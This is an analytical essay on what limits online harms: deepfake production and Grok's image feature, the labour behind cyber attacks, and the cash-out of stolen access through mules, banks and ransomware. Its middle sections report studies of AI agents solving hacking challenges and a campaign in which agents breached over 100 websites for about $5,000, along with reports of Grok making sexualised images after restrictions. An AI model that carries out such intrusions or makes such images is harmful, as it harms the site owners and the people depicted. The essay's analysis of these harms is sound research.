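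Tools that made deepfakes easy to produce existed well before Grok's new feature. In *Deepfakes on Demand* (2025), Hawkins, Mittelstadt and Russell counted almost 35,000 downloadable models for making deepfakes of people, with nearly 15 million downloads since November 2022. Of the more than 2,000 models they examined closely, 96% targeted women. Downloads don't measure how many images were made or how many people made them, but the totals show that production had already become much easier. The surge on X therefore suggests that the small remaining effort of finding and learning a tool had kept many people from making deepfakes.

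However, Grok also made distribution easier by publishing each image where others could see it. Users could already post fakes on X before December, so the audience alone doesn't explain the surge. But the public replies also showed other users what was possible, which probably led some of them to join in. The episode is strong evidence that an easy tool increases the number of images, but weaker evidence of how much of the increase came from easier production alone.

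### Closing a website and restricting a tool

If production was the constraint, making it difficult again should reduce the number of images. X limited Grok's feature to paying users on 9 January and added technical restrictions on 14 January. The published counts end before these changes could have had much effect. Engadget noted reports that the separate Grok app could still undress people in photographs after the restrictions on X. The News International cited a Reuters investigation in which Grok still produced sexualised images even when users said that the subjects had not consented. These findings show that the restrictions had gaps, but not how much the total fell. Researchers could repeat CCDH's sampling for the weeks after 14 January and check whether similar images became more common on other sites.

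The best before-and-after study, by Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro, examines a different kind of intervention. On 28 April 2025, the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act, which makes it a crime to publish intimate images without consent, including AI-made ones, and requires platforms to remove them on request. A week later MrDeepfakes, one of the largest sites for sexual deepfakes, closed after a company it depended on withdrew its service. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro measured weekly activity on three other forums from November 2024 to September 2025.

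For each forum, the researchers combined sections for other kinds of pornography into a mixture that had followed the same trend as the deepfake section before the two events. They estimated the effect as the gap between the deepfake section and the mixture afterwards. On one site, the deepfake section gained an average of 737 more posts a week than the mixture, and 111 more newly active contributors. A section for AI images on another site gained 103 more posts a week, and the request board gained about 3,300 more. To test whether chance could explain the gaps, the researchers repeated the calculation for the other sections as if the events had affected those instead, and none showed a comparable change. The result for the request board is the least certain because the board could be compared with only nine other sections, which gave it a one in ten chance of ranking first by luck. Two further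 categories on the second site showed no significant change.

Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro conclude that the pressure moved activity elsewhere without reducing it. This fits the idea that distribution was not the constraint, since people who lost a major outlet found others. But activity on the first site began to rise in mid-March, before the vote, possibly because users expected the law or because new British rules took effect that month. Improving AI tools are another possible cause. They would have made deepfakes easier to produce without affecting the ordinary pornography in the comparison sections, so a similar gap would have opened even if MrDeepfakes had stayed online.

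The study can't show what happens when a tool disappears, because the tools remained available. Some large AI image services tightened their rules around the same time, but people who had already downloaded a model could keep using it. By contrast, a company that runs a chatbot on its own computers can withdraw a feature from everyone at once. The Grok restrictions are therefore a better opportunity to measure the effect of making production harder, if someone counts the images made afterwards.

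### A test for other harmful items

One way to find other cases like this is to ask whether a single copy seen by one person hurts anyone. A sexual fake does when that person is the victim or her employer, but a false story about election fraud usually doesn't, because one reader can change very little.

Production is the constraint only if an item passes the test, was hard to make, and had no good substitute available to the would-be maker. A cruel anonymous letter passes the test because it can hurt the one person who reads it, but anyone who can write could always produce one, so AI adds little beyond fluency. Sexual images of a chosen person met the last two conditions until recently. The most realistic child abuse material may still meet them, since IWF analysts say that many of these images need powerful hardware and techniques that can take months to master. Easier tools could therefore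 increase the harm further.

Attack software fails the test because a malicious program harms nobody until someone uses it against a working system, which takes further labour and skill.

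## Attackers' labour and skill in cyber offence

For most of the internet's history, the labour and skill behind cyber attacks came from a small number of people. This scarcity largely explains why most internet users came to no harm in any given year, even though most of them ignored most security advice.

### Why most people escaped attack

Herley argues in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, a version of the article that supplied the profit threshold, that most internet users can't have a persistent attacker of their own. With two billion people online and a generous estimate of two million attackers, users would outnumber attackers by a thousand to one. Security engineers traditionally assume that each defender faces an attacker who keeps trying until something works, which makes a single open weakness as bad as a dozen. Herley's argument is that this assumption can't hold for everybody.

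Florêncio and Herley argue in *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* that an attacker who targets a million people must make a profit across all of them, so his success depends on how careful they all are and on what it costs to find the careless ones. An attacker who has chosen one victim needs only that person's weakest point. A habit that would be disastrous against a determined enemy may therefore be fairly safe against someone attacking many people for profit.

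How many people an attacker can target depends on the effort each one takes. Herley calls an attack scalable if doubling the number of targets hardly raises its cost, as with a bulk email. If an attack needs some work on each target, doubling the targets doubles the cost. Herley puts most kinds of attack in this second group, because anything a criminal can't fully automate adds a cost per person. But reaching millions of people with a scalable attack alerts defenders and attracts rival criminals.

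Researching each person takes time, so it isn't worth learning the names of a million people's dogs, and an attacker who does research is pushed towards a few victims worth far more than average. Herley's earlier paper, *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale* (2010), adds that the attacker must be able to tell from outside who those victims are. Otherwise he spends most of his hours on people who have nothing he can take.

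Loeb (2016) describes a survey of attackers in which the average respondent earned $28,744 a year for about 705 hours of attacks, or roughly $41 an hour. About 60% said they would give up on a target that took 40 extra hours, which is about $1,600 of their time at that rate. Respondents may exaggerate when describing their own crimes, so these figures are order-of-magnitude estimates at best. But they suggest that defenders could often deter attackers by making attacks take longer.

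### Attackers who avoid new work

Mass attackers also exploit few of the weaknesses available to them. Allodi and colleagues cite research that found real attacks on only about 100 of the 50,000 software flaws listed in public databases. They explain this with a model of a "work-averse" attacker, who won't build anything new while his existing attack still brings in enough.

In the model, an attack on a flaw can still break into *N*θe^(−λ*t*) machines at time *t*, where *N* is the number of machines in the population, θ is the fraction with the flaw, and λ is the rate at which owners install the fix. If owners fix 90% of affected machines within six months, half of those machines are fixed after about eight weeks. One study that Allodi and colleagues cite found that reaching 90% can take longer than six months, so an old attack continues to bring in money for a long time. The attacker pays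 almost nothing to keep using it but a large sum up front to replace it.

The replacement also adds less than it seems to. Suppose the old attack still opens 300,000 machines, and a new flaw in the same program would open 320,000, of which 300,000 are the same ones. The attacker would be paying for 20,000 extra machines. If each brings in 10 cents, the new attack earns $2,000, which doesn't justify an outlay of $10,000. He does better to wait until fixes have eaten away the first group. (All these numbers are invented.)

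The model also predicts that mass attackers will tend to use one flaw per version of a program and prefer flaws that are simple to exploit. Allodi and colleagues found both patterns in two million attack records from the security firm Symantec. They concluded that once criminals are attacking one flaw in a program on a large scale, defenders can mostly turn their attention elsewhere.

That advice depends on a new attack being expensive. If AI cut the cost in the example from $10,000 to $100, the 20,000 extra machines would be well worth the money, and the attacker would have no reason to wait. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that if technological constraints changed, they would have to revise the model's cost assumptions, at least in part.

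People without the skill to mount an attack could already buy it. Mass attackers seldom build their own attacks and usually take them from a shared pool, part of which criminals rent out. NCIS Norway's *Cybercrime 2026* (2026) describes an ecosystem in which commercialisation and the division of labour are lowering the threshold for serious crime. The marginal risk of AI is its effect compared with that market, which is smaller than its effect compared with an amateur working alone. It was probably much harder to hire someone to work patiently on one ordinary company after another.

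### The unused Uber logins

In 2016 two hackers stole records of approximately 57 million users and drivers of the ride-hailing company Uber, according to the U.S. Department of Justice. One of them later testified that they had no particular company in mind when they started, Courthouse News reported from the trial of Uber's former security chief.

In *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered*, the security adviser Sanabria (2026) describes how two hackers came to choose Uber as a target. They held more than 100,000 working stolen logins, ranked the companies they could access by website popularity, and found Uber at the top. They had used only one other set of logins by the time police arrested them, and Sanabria puts the unused share at 99.997%. His account, written ten years later, is less solid than testimony, and he may have undercounted the logins they used, since Fortune (2022) quotes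 prosecutors as saying that the hackers were extorting "other companies as well as Uber". Even if they had attacked ten companies, though, 99.99% of the logins would have gone unused.

The pair had more logins than they could use, much as Salvadoran banks had idle money. They lacked the time to look into each company, judge what its data was worth and pursue it. At one day per login, two people working 250 days a year would have needed 200 years to get through the list.

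The logins may have gone unused for reasons other than a shortage of labour. Many may have opened nothing of value, and the pair's decision to rank the companies suggests that they expected most of them to be worthless. The arrests also cut the pair's work short. The list alone doesn't show how many of the unused logins were profitable targets that nobody had time for and how many weren't worth the effort. Much cheaper labour would make the difference visible, because only the profitable targets would then come under attack.

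### From chatbots to agents in RAND's tests

Until recently, AI could not supply that labour. *Hacking with AI* (2024), from the Atlantic Council's DFRLab, found no evidence in February 2024 that language models could complete several phases of an attack without human help.

Chatbots that advise human attackers have helped them modestly, if at all. In a RAND study, *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks* (Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues, 2026), participants attempted "capture the flag" challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately vulnerable practice system. Some participants were novices and others had technical training, including a few with a background in security. The best chatbots of August 2025 gave them no statistically significant uplift. Participants almost never solved the harder challenges, even with eight hours to work.

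There can be a real effect even when a result isn't statistically significant, and the harder challenges were especially bad at revealing one. If nearly everyone fails with or without AI, the measured uplift will be close to zero however much the chatbot helped, because a person who is shown nine-tenths of a solution but can't finish it gets the same score as one who never started.

RAND then gave the same challenges to AI agents. Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues (2026), in *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices*, report that the agents solved every challenge in under an hour each, for less than $20 in total AI charges. The agents ran on two Anthropic models that were on general sale in April 2026, so the result doesn't depend on the stronger cyber models that companies keep from the public. The researchers gave instructions containing no real security knowledge and stepped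 in only when a program froze. At the rate in Loeb's survey, the time one person spent on a failed eight-hour attempt would have been worth about $330.

The later study used models that were about eight months newer and acted on their own, while the earlier models only gave advice. The results don't separate the effects of these two changes. A person using a chatbot has to understand each suggestion, carry it out correctly and describe what happened, and a novice can go wrong at any step. I expect the change from advising to acting explains much of the difference in results, but a proper test would give similar volunteers the newer models as chatbots only.

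The agents' success also isn't uplift in the strict sense, because Sperisen and colleagues compared the agents with the earlier volunteers and did not give them to new volunteers. They infer that anyone able to install the software could get the same results, but concede that some people would still find installing it daunting. At least one run was easier than it looked, because the model built on progress that a different model had already made on the same system. This saved time and money, so the run's cost understates the cost of starting from scratch.

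Other evidence suggests that the operator's ability still matters. Hack The Box, a company that runs hacking contests, compared 120 teams using AI agents with 958 teams of people working without them. Experienced teams gained a good deal from AI and less-skilled teams did worse with it, according to IT Brief New Zealand's *Agentic AI boosts elite cyber teams but hinders rookies* (2026). The teams may have differed in more than their tools. Still, the result is compatible with RAND's if inexperienced people mostly hinder the agent by steering it when it would have done better alone. Security researchers at Cisco Talos likewise found that criminals who use AI vary widely in sophistication, depending on how much they already knew.

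### Anthropic's study of banned accounts

Company records add to the evidence from tests by giving some idea of what attackers ask AI to do. Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, studied 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, combining the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second.

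About 69% of these people used the model to develop tools before an attack, while only 54 of the 832 (6.5%) used it to move through a network they had already entered. Those 54 scored about ten points above the average. Over the year, requests for standalone tools fell somewhat and requests for help during live operations rose, including from people with low or moderate skill. Technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28). If the trend is real, AI has begun to replace the labour and skill that attackers need once they have a tool. That need used to limit the number of attackers.

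Whether the rise is real depends on how the accounts entered the sample. Anthropic had caught all of the account holders, and Guru and colleagues kept only those whose activity they could describe in enough detail. They acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise. If the accounts were split about evenly between the two halves, chance could account for only about 7 of the 23 points. A change in selection could explain the whole rise, but only if a riskier account's odds of entering the sample, relative to a low-risk account's, became about 2.5 times higher within a year. That change is large but not absurd, since Anthropic was improving its detection and busier attackers leave more detail behind.

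The score also doesn't measure harm. The chain model multiplies its steps, but Guru and colleagues add the score's three parts so that someone who builds a dangerous program and never uses it still registers. That makes sense for a company deciding whom to investigate, but a rising score doesn't necessarily mean more victims.

The most serious case in the sample was an espionage campaign, disclosed by Anthropic in November 2025, that broke into government and critical infrastructure targets in several countries. It scored the maximum of 100, although the attackers used AI for a similar range of tasks to many medium-risk accounts. It differed from them in that the AI carried out many stages of the work itself, with people mostly directing it.

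### One hacker and 1,200 websites

The security company NorForge revealed the low-cost hacking campaign of autumn 2026. Its researcher Snorre (2026), in *Inside Cairn*, had found more than 20 control panels for AI agents that criminals had left open on the internet, which let him watch the agents at work. Fourteen of the panels probably belonged to one Chinese-speaking group or person, who seemed to want lasting access to online shops and payment systems to make money from later.

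Reuters examined the same records and interviewed the researcher. Its story, republished as Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026), gives the outcomes:

| Measure | Figure |
|---|---|
| Websites the agents tried to enter | more than 1,200 |
| Websites they entered | more than 100 |
| Estimated AI charges | about $5,000 |
| Typical time for a successful break-in | about 23 hours |
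| Period | about three weeks from 25 September |

The charges averaged about $4.17 per attempt. About one attempt in twelve worked, so each break-in cost about $50. If a person had spent one working day on each site, the 1,200 attempts would have taken 9,600 hours, nearly five years of full-time work.

The $5,000 is a rough estimate. NorForge never saw how much AI the agents used, according to Radar Digital's *AI agents breach more than 100 sites with Cairn tool* (2026), and acknowledged considerable uncertainty. It assumed an average of about $5 per project and a success rate of about 10%, though different groups counted different things as success. Even if the true cost were three times as high, each break-in would have cost only $150. The $5,000 also leaves out the hacker's own time, the rented computers and the risk of prison. Adding 100 hours of his time at $41 an hour, a generous allowance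 for someone who gave his agents very short instructions, would raise the original estimate to about $91 per break-in.

The damage from the break-ins is far less clear. Reuters couldn't establish how much data the hacker took. The farm equipment maker Deere had no indication that anyone had reached sensitive information. The home appliance maker SharkNinja told Reuters that the affected site held only product support information, and the engine maker Cummins was still investigating a supplier-run site. Most of the other victims didn't reply. Another hacker whom NorForge watched did steal a large collection of credit card data, and in September a different security firm had linked an AI-driven campaign to 25 breached companies and at least 600,000 stolen card records.

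Observers disagree about how impressive the agents were. Sanabria stresses that about 90% of attempts failed and that most of the weaknesses were simple to prevent. NorForge's researcher, who has nearly three decades in the field, was struck by how resourceful the agents had been against one large company. He told Reuters, "It's not script kiddie stuff", using a term for amateurs who run other people's programs. Both can be right, since an operator who tries 1,200 sites will mostly get into the poorly secured ones and occasionally into a harder one. NorForge could see only criminals careless enough to leave their panels open.

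### A longer list of targets worth attacking

When one try in twelve succeeds, a break-in is worth attempting only if the gain is more than twelve times the cost of a try. That threshold is $50 for an agent at $4.17 per try, and about $3,900 for a person who spends eight hours per site at $41 an hour. The next table applies these thresholds to an invented population of websites, assuming that people and agents succeed equally often.

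| Gain from one break-in | Number of such sites | By hand | With agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| $50,000 | 100 | Worth trying | Worth trying |
| $1,000 | 10,000 | Not worth trying | Worth trying |
| $20 | 1,000,000 | Not worth trying | Not worth trying |

The number of sites worth attacking grows from 100 to 10,100. The richest hundred were already worth attacking, so their risk changes least. The risk rises most for the 10,000 in the middle, which had been safe because they weren't worth a day's work. A million very small sites remain unprofitable to attack, though someone who isn't after money could still attack them.

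These thresholds assume that the thief receives the gain as cash, but turning access into cash is often the hardest step. If only one break-in in twenty yielded cash, the agent's threshold would rise from $50 to $1,000, and most of the middle row would drop off the list again.

Cheap attempts also let criminals be less selective, as the profit threshold implies. Suppose a criminal expects $5,000 from each profitable site, and one site in 10,000 is profitable. By hand, one attempt in 15 has to pay, so he needs some outward sign that is about 660 times as common among profitable sites as among the rest. At the agents' prices, only one attempt in 1,200 has to pay, so a sign 8 times as common is enough. Herley compares this kind of sorting to mammography. After decades of refinement, a mammogram is about 14 times as likely to give a positive result in a woman with cancer as in a woman without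 it. Agents therefore lower the ratio the criminal needs from far above a mammogram's to below it.

The Uber hackers judged companies' value by their fame. At $4.17 per company, they could have used $5,000 worth of agents to look at about 1,200 companies, and probably more, because using a working login should take less effort than breaking in. That budget still wouldn't have covered the whole list, which would have cost over $400,000 at the same rate.

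Agents therefore haven't made this work scalable in Herley's sense. The total cost still grows in proportion to the number of targets, so 2,400 sites would cost about $10,000, and one attempt on each of Herley's two billion users would cost more than $8 billion. But agents have changed the cost per target. Attackers are now limited by money for AI charges rather than by hours of human attention, and money is easier to get, especially for a criminal who profited from earlier break-ins.

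Delay is a weaker defence against agents than against human attackers. Forty extra hours of work cost a human attacker about $1,600 and deterred most of those surveyed. At a hypothetical $1 an hour, the same delay would cost an agent's owner $40 and need none of his attention. Obstacles that an agent can't get past therefore become more valuable relative to those that only take time.

### Active defenders and defenders' own agents

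The agents solved all of RAND's challenges and got into fewer than one in ten of the real websites. The two figures measure different things, but the gap is a reason not to treat test results as forecasts. RAND's practice systems were vulnerable by design, and nobody was watching them. A real company may notice and block an intruder, or may have no weakness that the agent can find. Sperisen and colleagues think such tests are close to saturation and want future ones to include people defending the system, which is more expensive and makes the result depend on the defenders' skill. A failed attack doesn't rule out later success, since the attacker can retry with a better model.

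Defenders can buy the same labour. Some of the open panels that NorForge found seemed to belong to legitimate security testers, whom companies hire to attack their systems. Sperisen and colleagues point out that tests that measure only attack leave out whatever AI does for defenders. Guru and colleagues expect capable AI to help defenders more than attackers in the long run, after a difficult transition, though Anthropic, which sells AI to defenders, has an interest in that forecast. Defenders have a clear advantage in needing to search only their own systems, while attackers pay for eleven failures for every success.

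A defender who finds a weakness still has to fix it. That means installing the fix, checking that nothing else breaks and perhaps taking the site offline for an hour, and this work has been slow even when the fix was free and public. Sanabria blames weak incentives for the survival of flaws that are easy to prevent. Large companies can assign both agents and engineers to the problem, but the owner of a small online shop might spend a few dollars to learn about a flaw and have nobody on staff who can fix it.

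## Turning a break-in into money

An attacker who breaks into a small shop's website has customer records or control of a computer, but he still has to turn them into cash that nobody can take back. This last step, called cash-out, depends on banks, accomplices and whether the victim pays. Agents that break in for $50 a time don't necessarily make cash-out easier.

### Stolen passwords and money mules

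Florêncio and Herley argue in *Is Everything We Know About Password-Stealing Wrong?* that stolen bank passwords are very hard to turn into cash. They start from the Federal Reserve's Regulation E, which limits a US consumer's loss from online bank fraud to $50. Most banks refund everything. If a password were enough to send money untraceably and irreversibly, any customer could empty her own account, blame a thief and collect the refund. Banks offer the refund anyway, so they must be able to reverse transfers that need only a password.

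This is an inference from the banks' incentives, but some recoveries support it. Florêncio and Herley list five thefts from small organisations that totalled about $5 million, and banks blocked or reversed about $4 million. The cases come from one journalist's reporting, so they may not be typical.

To keep stolen money, a thief needs a money mule, someone who receives it in an ordinary bank account and forwards it in a way the bank can't reverse. Many mules think they have taken a job with a foreign company, and most handle only one transfer. In the paper's example, a thief moves $9,000 from a victim's account to a mule, who keeps $900 as commission and forwards $8,100. The bank then discovers the fraud and reverses the first transfer. The victim loses nothing, and the mule owes the $8,100 that the thief now has.

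Stolen passwords were far more plentiful than mules. Researchers who examined Torpig, a network of infected computers, found 8,310 stolen bank logins in ten days, or about 303,000 a year. If each mule handled one transfer, thieves would have needed about 303,000 mules to use a year's logins from that one network. Cisco, which sells network and security equipment, estimated in 2010 that there could be as many as 10,000 stolen credentials for each available mule. At a ratio close to that, a gang would roughly double its income by doubling its mules but gain almost nothing from doubling its stock of passwords.

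Low prices also suggest that stolen bank logins are plentiful. Florêncio and Herley put the asking price at no more than 5% of the money in the accounts. The security firm Symantec had found accounts worth an estimated $5.3 billion on offer for $163 million, or about 3%. At those prices, whoever empties the account keeps nearly all the money.

The prices are the weakest part of the evidence because they are only offers, and Florêncio and Herley say that no published account had recorded a completed sale. Fake logins may also have lowered the prices. Cisco's ratio is an upper estimate. The argument also covers only American consumers, and it would fail wherever a password alone can send money that the bank can't recall. But the Torpig count and the reversed transfers support the same conclusion, and they don't depend on login prices.

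### Three banks behind the spam trade

Customers willingly pay for fake pills and pirated software, but the sellers still need a bank that will accept the card payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues (2011) looked for the most vulnerable part of this business. They collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam between August and October 2010 and identified the sites that sold medicines, replica luxury goods and software. They made more than 100 test purchases and learned from the card issuer which bank had received each payment.

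Three banks handled payments for over 95% of the goods, measured by the volume of spam advertising them. This figure assumes that sites of the same brand used the same bank, because the researchers hadn't bought from every site. Their repeat purchases mostly supported this assumption.

The banks were a chokepoint, a step that many offenders must pass through and that is hard to replace. Opening a new merchant account took days or weeks, and few banks knowingly accepted such business. In test purchases over the next four months, the researchers found only one bank they hadn't already seen. A single company had registered almost 40% of the web addresses, but it wasn't a chokepoint because a spammer who lost an address could buy another for less than a dollar.

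Visa put pressure on those accounts by tightening its rules in 2011, and brand owners began to make test purchases and report the sellers' accounts to the card networks, which could fine the banks. *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012) measured the results by attempting 676 purchases from 40 sales networks over two years.

Sellers of counterfeit software were hit hardest. Until November 2011, four banks handled their payments. A large software maker then began a sustained series of complaints, and the sellers spread across eleven new banks while many more test purchases failed. McCoy and colleagues describe the result as the "decimation" of card-funded sales. They also report that one of the four banks was caught up in a banking crisis at about the same time, so the complaints don't explain all of the disruption. Some test purchases may have failed only because sellers had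 learned to spot test buyers.

Interventions against the pharmacies were less thorough and did less damage. Some networks closed and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment, but the trade survived. When one Latvian bank dropped nearly all such customers in February 2011, the sellers found other banks. Losing a bank seriously harmed the sellers only when somebody kept reporting the replacement banks.

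### How cryptocurrency loosened the constraint

Ransomware avoids both problems. It is software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, and many gangs now also steal data and threaten to publish it. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* (2018) points out that the criminals don't need to resell anything, because they profit from what owners will pay for their own data. Victims also send the money themselves, so the thief doesn't have to use a stolen password and get past the bank's fraud checks.

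Collecting the ransom was still awkward. *Cryptographic ransomware encryption detection* (2023) traces the difficulty back to the first ransomware in 1989. Before cryptocurrency, criminals who wanted to stay anonymous used premium-rate text messages and prepaid vouchers. *Understanding Crypto-Ransomware* (2023) reports that CryptoLocker, which appeared in 2013, at first offered victims four ways to pay and eventually settled on Bitcoin. Nobody can reverse a Bitcoin payment, although the recipient can choose to refund it. Criminals paid in Bitcoin therefore no longer needed mules to make payments final, which had been the mules' main job.

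Ransom income then grew sharply. *Ransomware Payments in the Bitcoin Ecosystem* traced at least $12.8 million to 35 types of ransomware between 2013 and mid-2017. *Showing the Receipts* (2024) cites totals of $220 million for 2019 and more than $983 million for 2021, though the comparison exaggerates the growth because the earlier count covered fewer gangs. Bitcoin was not the only cause, since gangs had also begun renting their software to partners and publishing stolen data to put more pressure on victims. Still, this is probably the clearest case in computer crime where an easier way to collect money was followed by much more crime, and it happened years before AI agents could break into computers.

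### More attacks without more money

Once moving the money had become easy, gangs depended more on whether victims would pay. Recent figures suggest that victims' willingness to pay now limits gangs' income more than the number of break-ins does. *Total Ransomware Payments Stagnate for Second Consecutive Year, While Attacks Escalate* (Chainalysis, 2026) compares claimed attacks with the ransoms Chainalysis traced on blockchains, the public ledgers that record cryptocurrency payments. Claimed attacks rose about 50% in 2025, while payments fell about 8%, from $892 million to $820 million. Payments per claimed attack therefore fell about 39% (0.92 ÷ 1.5 ≈ 0.61).

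That comparison slightly understates 2025 payments, because Chainalysis keeps finding more payments after it publishes. Its first estimate for 2024 was $813 million, and it expects the 2025 total to approach or exceed $900 million. Crowdfund Insider's *Ransomware Activity Continues to Expand But Payments to Bad Actors Stagnated* (2026) reports a separate estimate by TRM Labs, another firm that traces cryptocurrency.

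| Estimate for 2025 | Claimed attacks | Total payments | Payments per claimed attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chainalysis, as published | up 50% | down 8% | down 39% |
| Chainalysis, if the total reaches $900 million | up 50% | up 1% | down 33% |
| TRM Labs | up over 40% | steady, about $850 million | down at least 29% |

The fall came from fewer victims paying, since those who did pay paid more. Chainalysis puts the share of victims who paid at about 28%, possibly a record low, and Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low* gives Chainalysis's 2024 figure as 63.8%. Claimed attacks rose by 50%, so if both figures are right, the number of payers fell by about a third and the average payment rose by about 40%. The gangs' income did not rise with the number of claimed attacks, but it would have more than doubled at the same average payment if victims had paid at the 2024 rate.

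Access to victims' networks also became cheaper. Ransomware gangs often buy it from brokers, criminals who break into networks and sell the access. The average price fell from about $1,427 in early 2023 to $439 in early 2026, according to Darkweb IQ, a cybercrime prevention firm quoted by Chainalysis. Darkweb IQ partly attributes the fall to automation and AI-assisted tools, which have produced an oversupply of cheap access that is hard to use. Access that gives full control of a large company's network still sells at a premium.

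Brokers who sell access to hacked networks received at least $14 million in 2025, 1.7% of what ransomware gangs took in. Even if the gangs had bought all of that access, getting it for free would have increased the money they kept by less than 2% of their income. The $14 million leaves out break-ins that gangs do themselves, and brokers also sell to one another and to spies.

Chainalysis found that in the 30 days after unusually large payments to access brokers, ransom payments worldwide and the number of American victims named by gangs were both higher than on an average day in 2025. That pattern would be surprising if gangs already had more access than they could use, so that more of it never led to more money. But gangs may buy access when they already have the people and time for a new round of attacks.

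The gap between attacks and income seems to have persisted into 2026. The security firm GuidePoint counted 2,760 claimed victims in the third quarter, up 75% in a year (Hinton, 2026, *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds*). Another firm, Comparitech, counted 2,627 (Coker, 2026, *Q3 2026 Sets New Record for Ransomware Attacks*). GuidePoint also negotiates with gangs for its clients. Half of its 18 clients in the third quarter of 2025 paid, compared with about six of 29 a year later. The average payment rose from $240,000 to $321,000, but the average over all cases, including those that paid nothing, fell from $120,000 to about $66,000. If these clients were typical, the gangs would have made about the same total as before from 75% more victims. They probably aren't typical, since GuidePoint says its cases lean towards the severe ones. The sample is also small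 enough that three different decisions would have moved the 2026 payment rate by ten percentage points.

### One gang, five campaigns

The gang Cl0p is a better test because it repeated much the same crime for years. In each campaign it used a newly discovered flaw in widely used business software to steal data from many organisations at once, then demanded money to keep the data private. In *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026), Coveware, which negotiates with gangs on victims' behalf, estimates how many victims paid.

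| Software that Cl0p exploited | Organisations affected | Share that paid | Implied payers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accellion, 2021 | over 100 | close to 25% | about 25 or more |
| GoAnywhere, 2023 | 100–150 | close to 20% | 20–30 |
| MOVEit, 2023 | 2,000–3,000 | about 2.5% | 50–75 |
| Cleo, 2024 | several hundred | none in Coveware's cases | unknown |

MOVEit came only a few months after GoAnywhere and had about twenty times as many victims, but only two or three times as many payers. Getting more victims per attack therefore raised income far less than proportionally. Part of the fall in the payment rate reflects the particular thefts, since many MOVEit victims could work out what Cl0p had taken and the Cleo data wasn't very sensitive. In the fifth campaign, against Oracle business software in 2025, victims often couldn't tell what was missing and much of the data was sensitive, yet Coveware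 saw one of the lowest payment rates of any Cl0p campaign.

Coveware attributes the fall mostly to what victims have learned. A company that pays must still notify regulators and customers, and may still face lawsuits. The gang may also keep the data and demand more money. When police disrupted the LockBit gang, they found that it had often kept the data of victims who had paid, according to SC Media's *Ransomware payments fail to prevent repeat attacks, new data shows* (2026).

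A thief's income still depends on what data he happens to find, because companies face less legal pressure over stolen product designs than over stolen customer records. GuidePoint found that payments to ShinyHunters, a gang that also steals data without locking files, averaged about $600,000 per victim in 2026. It had not confirmed any payments from Cl0p's latest campaign, which claimed about 71 victims and yielded mainly engineering files.

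### Problems with the ransomware figures

Other samples give very different payment rates. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that its clients' payment rates rose slightly in the third quarter of 2026, and that the median payment rose 167% to $400,000. Coveware regards the higher rates as normal variation, and nearly 80% of its cases still ended without payment. According to SC Media, the security firm Proofpoint found that 54% of victims worldwide paid, and 58% of those in Britain. The figures from Verizon's 2026 breach report that Trent (2026) quotes in *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* imply a rate of 31%.

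These firms counted different groups of victims. A company that calls in a negotiator has more reason to consider paying than one that restores its files from a backup. No single rate describes all victims, so a trend within one firm's cases is more informative than a comparison between firms. Even a trend can be misleading if the mix of cases changes, and a fall from 63.8% to 28% in a single year is steep enough to suggest that the mix changed.

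The attack counts are even less reliable. Most come from leak sites, web pages where gangs name their victims, and Chainalysis warns that some claims are false. The incident response firm Arete saw gangs repost old victims and copy names from their rivals' sites. If all the 2024 claims were genuine, nearly four in ten of the 2025 claims would have had to be false for payments per real attack to have stayed level, which would be a very large change in one year.

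The list of claimed attacks also grows when more victims refuse to pay, because gangs often remove those who do pay. If a gang attacks 1,000 companies, names them all, and removes every one that pays, 360 names remain when 64% pay and 720 remain when 28% pay. Some of the 50% rise in claimed attacks may therefore come from more victims refusing to pay. This makes the growth in attacks less certain, but it fits well with the idea that getting paid is what limits gangs.

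Gangs may also have changed their targets. Corsin Camichel, who founded the tracking service eCrime.ch, told Chainalysis that gangs were choosing more small and medium-sized companies, assuming these would pay faster. Smaller victims would lower the income per attack even if companies were just as willing to pay. But the median payment rose from about $12,700 to $59,600 in 2025, which The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* attributes to gangs pursuing larger victims. Both accounts could be true of different gangs, but the rise in the median makes it unlikely that smaller victims explain the whole fall.

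Criminals are also working on how they get paid. Arete has seen gangs analyse stolen files to make more specific threats, and researchers have found some experimenting with AI to run negotiations. According to Claims Journal, one of the hackers NorForge watched in autumn 2026 tried to have AI agents rob a cryptocurrency exchange. That kind of theft would not require a money mule or a victim willing to pay.

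### Harm without payment

Victims can lose far more than criminals collect in ransom. The 2025 attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover stopped production in several countries and caused an estimated $2.5 billion of economic damage, three times the ransom payments that Chainalysis traced worldwide that year. The casino company MGM refused to pay after an attack in 2023 but still estimated its costs at over $100 million, according to ASIS International's *Global Ransomware Payments Reached $1.1B in 2023*. Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026), a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders at organisations hit by ransomware, found that the median payment had fallen while the average recovery cost had risen.

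When victims refuse to pay, crime becomes less profitable, but the attacks that still happen aren't necessarily less harmful. A gang that needs a certain income might attack more companies, causing more damage for the same income. Coveware also expects some gangs to go back to locking files, which is more disruptive, because a company that can't operate is more likely to pay than one that fears embarrassment. Over time, though, low returns should drive some criminals out, and fewer payments leave the rest with less money for the next attack.

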